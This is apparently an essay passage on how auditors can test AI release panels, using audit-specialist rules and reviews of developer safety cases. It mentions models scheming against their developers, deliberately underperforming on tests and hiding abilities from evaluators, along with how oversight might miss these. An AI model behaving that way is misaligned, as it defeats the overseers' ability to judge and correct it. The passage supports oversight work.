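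Silent approval isn't always a rubber stamp either, because a small, correct change may need no comment. In the study, after the company set its target, pull requests it labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than similar ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers may have been paying closer attention to AI's work, or they may have been overloaded and slow to reply.

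*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, who presumably knew the code better. An auditor could check whether a release panel's scrutiny is similarly mismatched to risk by comparing the risk of each release with the time the panel spent on it and the number of questions it asked. If the most capable new model got no more attention than a minor update, the panel was probably following a routine.

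### When the signs become targets

A panel can learn to produce the signs of a substantive approval. If auditors count questions, members will ask more questions. The panel can also write minutes that describe a debate nobody had, or attach a condition that the team had already met. The software company's experience suggests that the worst effects may appear in work that isn't measured. Its developers didn't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The added work seemed real, but review suffered, and the target didn't count review.

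An auditor can reduce the problem by not setting quotas. The cytology rule is a good model because it sets a maximum workload and forbids laboratories from treating that maximum as a target. A developer could similarly set a minimum reading time without rewarding anyone for exceeding it. The auditor can also vary which signs she checks and rely on records that several people would have to fake together, such as the messages and log entries behind the June rerun.

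The table ranks the signs from hardest to easiest to fake, based on my judgement of the work or money involved.

| Sign | Cheapest way to fake it |
|---|---|
| The panel refuses a model that would have sold well | Refuse a model that the company had already decided to drop |
| The model or its safeguards change after the review | Leave a planned change until the panel asks for it |
| The developer meets hard conditions before release | Choose conditions that are nearly complete |
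| Reviewers gain nothing from the launch | Change their bonuses but still promote people who say yes |
| Members can explain the decision when questioned at short notice | Have someone brief them on the likely questions |
| Evidence is complete before the company fixes the date | Keep the planned date out of writing |
| Someone records a dissent | Ask a colleague to raise a mild objection |
| Members ask specific questions | Have a model write ten questions from the pack |
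| Members spend long enough reading | Leave the file open |

The first three require the developer to give up revenue, engineering time or a launch date. But a company can present something it was going to do anyway as a response to the review, so the auditor should look for plans dated before the review. If the identity checks were already on the product team's schedule in January, the panel's condition in March added nothing.

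Specific questions used to be harder to fake, because a member had to read the pack, which is part of the review, to think of good ones. Now a model can write them in seconds, so they are weaker evidence of a substantive review unless the member can explain why she asked them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test this kind of understanding in research that AI systems largely carry out and people approve. An auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who may not use AI to answer. They get too little notice to catch up on what they didn't know. The auditor asks follow-up questions to detect rehearsed answers, and the people questioned must say if they learned something only after approving the work. If they can't explain the work, the developer has to pause any release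 that depends on it until they can. The paper details the procedure, from choosing the work to grading and appeals, but reports no trial.

The same approach could work for a release panel. The auditor might call the head of security the day after the vote and ask which result came closest to changing his mind. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If 25% of the work would fail, nine audits give a 90% chance, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 45 audits. With five panel members and six releases a year, the auditor could hold 30 such conversations annually. If one in ten would reveal a failure, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, because a rushed launch would leave all five members poorly prepared.

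Signs that are easy to fake are still worth checking, mainly because their absence is informative. People don't fake a record if they don't expect anyone to read it. Cigna's doctors could have left each batch of claims open for an hour before signing it, but they had no reason to, and the company's own spreadsheet recorded how fast they worked.

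## When does the auditor need a machine learning specialist, and how far can that specialist be relied on?

The auditor who tested the invented developer's June release knew little about AI, but she caught the head of security's one oversight by comparing two numbers. However, she also accepted an explanation she couldn't judge, that the model had solved four industrial control challenges with a single trick. A rerun with a different flaw in each challenge gave a lower score, which seemed to confirm the explanation.

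The auditor could confirm from the log that the rerun took place. She couldn't tell whether the new flaws were also harder to exploit, which would also help explain the lower score. A specialist could check by giving both sets of challenges to an older model, or by timing human experts on them.

### What a generalist can check

The auditor needs a specialist when she couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The PCAOB staff's *Considerations* on specialists, discussed below, lists failing to bring one in for work beyond the auditor's own skills among the common deficiencies. Most subjects in a release sign-off include some work she can do herself and some that needs a specialist.

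| Subject | A generalist can find out | A specialist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test effort | Whether the team changed the time limits or the number of attempts | Whether the tools and instructions drew out the model's full ability |
| Excluded runs | Whether a written rule covers each one | Whether the model really cheated |
| Surprising results | Whether the panel asked for a cause and saw evidence | Whether the evidence supports that cause |
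| Deliberate underperformance | Whether anyone tested for it | Whether the test could have detected it |
| Meaning of the score | Whether the panel set its limit before testing | Whether the challenges resemble real attacks |

A machine learning specialist can't answer everything in the last column either. It takes a security expert to judge whether the challenges resemble real attacks, and a virologist to make a judgement about pathogens. Someone who has trained large models may never have tested one for dangerous abilities.

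### The PCAOB's rules on specialists

The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as an actuary or a petroleum engineer. How an auditor may use the specialist's work depends mostly on who hired them:

- A company's specialist helps to prepare the figures. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, the auditor assesses the specialist's skill and whether the company could influence the findings. She tests the company data that the specialist used, and evaluates whether the assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate.
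- A specialist employed by the audit firm joins the audit team. Under PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the auditor supervises the specialist's work and reviews the resulting report. The specialist must be independent of the company.
- An outside specialist engaged by the audit firm comes under PCAOB's *AS 1210*. The auditor looks for jobs, investments, family ties or contracts that connect the specialist to the company. If she finds any that affect objectivity, she must test more of the work or engage someone else.

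Whichever of her own specialists she uses, the auditor agrees the scope in writing, including who will test the data, assumptions and methods. Afterwards she checks that the specialist did the agreed work and that the conclusions follow from the results and fit the other evidence. If the report contains a disclaimer that limits its use, or an assumption without a reasonable basis, more work is ordinarily needed.

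At the invented developer, the evaluation team are the company's specialists, because they produce the evidence that the panel relies on. An outside laboratory that the developer hires is in much the same position. The PCAOB staff publication *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) describes an oil company's engineer who estimates its reserves, reports to the CFO and gets much of his pay according to earnings. An auditor needs more persuasive evidence to rely on him than on an outside actuary with no other ties to the company. A head of evaluations who owns shares in an AI developer and reports to its head of product is closer to the engineer.

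The staff also found auditors who put a company specialist's report in the file without evaluating it. Others checked the financial data a specialist had used but not the geological data or the list of employees. The equivalent for a release would be checking the totals in a biology report without asking which version of the model the laboratory tested.

The PCAOB's rules on specialists exclude information technology, which it regards as part of auditing, and machine learning could fall on either side. Reading an evaluation log probably counts as information technology, but judging whether a model hid an ability probably doesn't. The auditor has to supervise the work in both cases, so the person's skill matters more than the classification. The PCAOB suggests judging skill by certification, experience and reputation. Certification helps little in a field with no established licence, so the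 auditor should ask which evaluations the specialist has run and whether later results confirmed their findings.

### The valuation specialist whose finding went nowhere

An auditor can use a good specialist and still reach the wrong conclusion about a control. In one case from the 2010 inspections, a valuation specialist's finding led a company to correct its asset values. The PCAOB staff faulted the audit team for not treating the company's failure to notice that its own assumptions were unsupported as a control deficiency.

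Suppose the company valued the assets at $60 million, the specialist's range was $40 million to $50 million, and the company then changed its figure to $48 million. The accounts are now reasonable, but the manager who approved $60 million is still in charge of the review. If the specialist comes once a year, the next unsupported assumption might go unnoticed for several months.

The $12 million correction is only a starting point for judging how serious the weakness is, because reviewers who didn't question one assumption might not question another that would cause a larger error.

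The same thing could easily happen with a release. Suppose the auditor's specialist finds that the evaluation team gave the model poor tools for the cyber challenges. With better tools it solves nine of the 20 instead of five, and the panel adds identity checks before releasing it. Everyone may feel that the specialist has solved the problem. The auditor still has to decide why the panel hadn't noticed:

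- If the pack described the tools and no member questioned them, the control failed in operation. This is also true if no member knew enough to question them.
- If the panel's rule didn't require the pack to describe the tools, or anyone to check them, the design was at fault.
- If a member had already asked for the better test before the specialist raised it, the control was working.

If the auditor asks only whether the scores were right, the specialist may not think to report what a competent panel would have noticed. The written scope should therefore include that question. The specialist can then say whether the poor tools would have been obvious to an expert, and the auditor can decide what that implies about the control.

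### How auditors treat their specialists' doubts

In *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (Griffith, 2014), 28 auditors with long experience of using valuation specialists described how they worked with them. The specialists did many of the hardest parts of auditing an estimate, and the auditors reached the overall conclusion. The auditors tended to make the specialists' work conform to the audit team's existing view. They also depended on work that they couldn't review as they would a colleague's.

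*Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2019) drew on interviews with 28 auditors and 14 specialists and concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". Interviews can't show how often this happens, and an auditor may sometimes be right to overrule a specialist who knows less about the company. But an auditor who has already decided that an estimate is sound gets little from a specialist's report if she edits it to agree with her.

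The 2014 work also included an experiment on caveats, the reservations that specialists attach to otherwise clean results. Auditors evaluated a biased estimate, and all received the same work from a specialist. The caveats improved the judgements of auditors who saw the client as less credible, but those who saw the client as more credible discounted the caveats and judged the biased estimate more reasonable.

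That finding is worrying for AI, because an auditor will probably find a leading developer's scientists very credible. Suppose her specialist writes that the cyber scores look right, "although the model may have recognised some challenges from training". The developer's chief scientist, whose judgement as reviewer she is supposed to be checking, then tells her this is unlikely. She may drop the caveat without anyone testing it.

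The auditor could reduce the risk by writing down what each caveat would mean for her conclusion before she hears the developer's answer. The caveat about training might mean asking for new challenges that the model can't have seen. She should keep the specialist's first draft and ask him to confirm in writing that her final report represents his findings fairly. Under AS 1201, members of an audit team are already responsible for raising disagreements they consider significant.

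A specialist's doubts aren't enough if the person in charge of the audit can ignore them. *Auditors* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2017) describes KPMG's audit of New Century Financial, a mortgage company. By the school's account, KPMG's in-house specialists documented problems, but the audit partner ignored their warning and let the company file its accounts with the problems uncorrected.

### What outsiders found in a Google DeepMind safety case

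Outside experts have started to examine developers' safety arguments in detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

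Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed possible flaws, and criticised each other's work.

Some of the problems the reviewers found could be spotted without any knowledge of machine learning. The case didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within the AI laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. An auditor would have to find that out before treating the case as evidence for an approval.

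The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers pointed to two accidents:

- A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost it over $460 million.

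Nobody involved needed any stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

The objection is good, but its examples aren't equally strong. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Google DeepMind could reply that both companies noticed the damage quickly, and that a schemer would have to avoid being stopped for long enough to do more harm. But the reviewers found that the case supported the premise with only a short paragraph, labelled "threat modelling and examples". If the premise is wrong, low scores on stealth tests are much less reassuring.

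Barrett and colleagues still called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications. They could review it only because Google DeepMind had published it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI went further in some ways by signing agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026 for a first phase of "embedded" assessments. The table is based on the account on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements.

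| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
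| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's access includes unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the staff who can explain them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

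Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored alerts for a week. Apollo can report this if the monitoring records show it. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the ignored alerts. An auditor who wants to use Apollo's work should therefore ask for the unredacted reports and every attestation OpenAI refused.

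OpenAI says that assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, under protocols that balance deep access with security and confidentiality. It developed the protocols with the assessors' input, and notes that there are no standard norms for such work yet. This is reasonable for a pilot, because giving outsiders access to unreleased models and training data is a security risk.

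Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors can't use the company's Slack messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was narrower than METR had proposed. Calvin still considered the projects reasonable collaborations.

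Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further and argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, which ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. But they had also worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, so they know better than most critics what outsiders can miss.

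By the PCAOB's distinctions, the four assessors are closer to a company's specialists than an auditor's, because OpenAI chose them and agreed their scope. Their findings could still be strong evidence, as the outside actuary's are, but an auditor would have to evaluate their work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a further project of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is the part most relevant to release approvals, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

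### Few experts, and many with ties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system in which independent auditors would verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. Audits would cover decision-making as well as models, so a release sign-off would be in scope. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires wider access and less trust in the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level.

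To protect independence, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, and for standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. The proposal also includes accreditation for auditors and a body like the PCAOB to oversee them.

Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose, helped write the paper. They know the work, but their employers could gain from a rule that requires more of it. The overlap suggests that few organisations can do this kind of assessment. Barrett's team needed four person-months to review one argument about one risk. If the invented developer had three such arguments for each of its six releases, reviewing them at that rate would take six people a year, although later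 reviews would probably go faster. A specialist could not finish such a review in the panel's seven days, so he would have to begin while the team was still testing.

Ties to developers are hard to avoid in such a small field. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but he still thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work. If an auditor rejected every specialist with a connection to a developer, she might have nobody left. The PCAOB staff treat an outside specialist's objectivity as a spectrum, and let auditors use a less objective specialist if they test more of the work. She could give the more conflicted specialist the questions that are easiest to check, such as whether a rerun used the right settings.

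A specialist who is financially independent of the developer can still share its evaluators' blind spots. Evaluators at developers and outside organisations read the same papers, use similar tests and sometimes move between the two. Suppose the evaluation team misses 30% of the serious flaws in its tests, and a specialist would also miss 30% if he reviewed them alone. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the flaws get past both. If the specialist is just as skilled but thinks so much like the team that he misses 70% of the flaws it missed, 21% get past both.

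The auditor can check for this by asking the specialist to list the ways the tests could be wrong before he reads the team's own list. If the lists match almost exactly, she should consider bringing in a second person from a different field. Barrett's team used established safety engineering methods and drew its counterexamples from a software outage and a trading loss, not from AI research.

The auditor can usually rely more on a flaw that a specialist finds than on a clean opinion. If the specialist says the time limit cut short two website attacks, the evaluation team can rerun them to check. His opinion that the tests drew out everything the model can do may be right, but he may have missed a method that a user will try next month. The auditor can ask him which methods he tried and for how long, and check that the panel saw that list before it voted.
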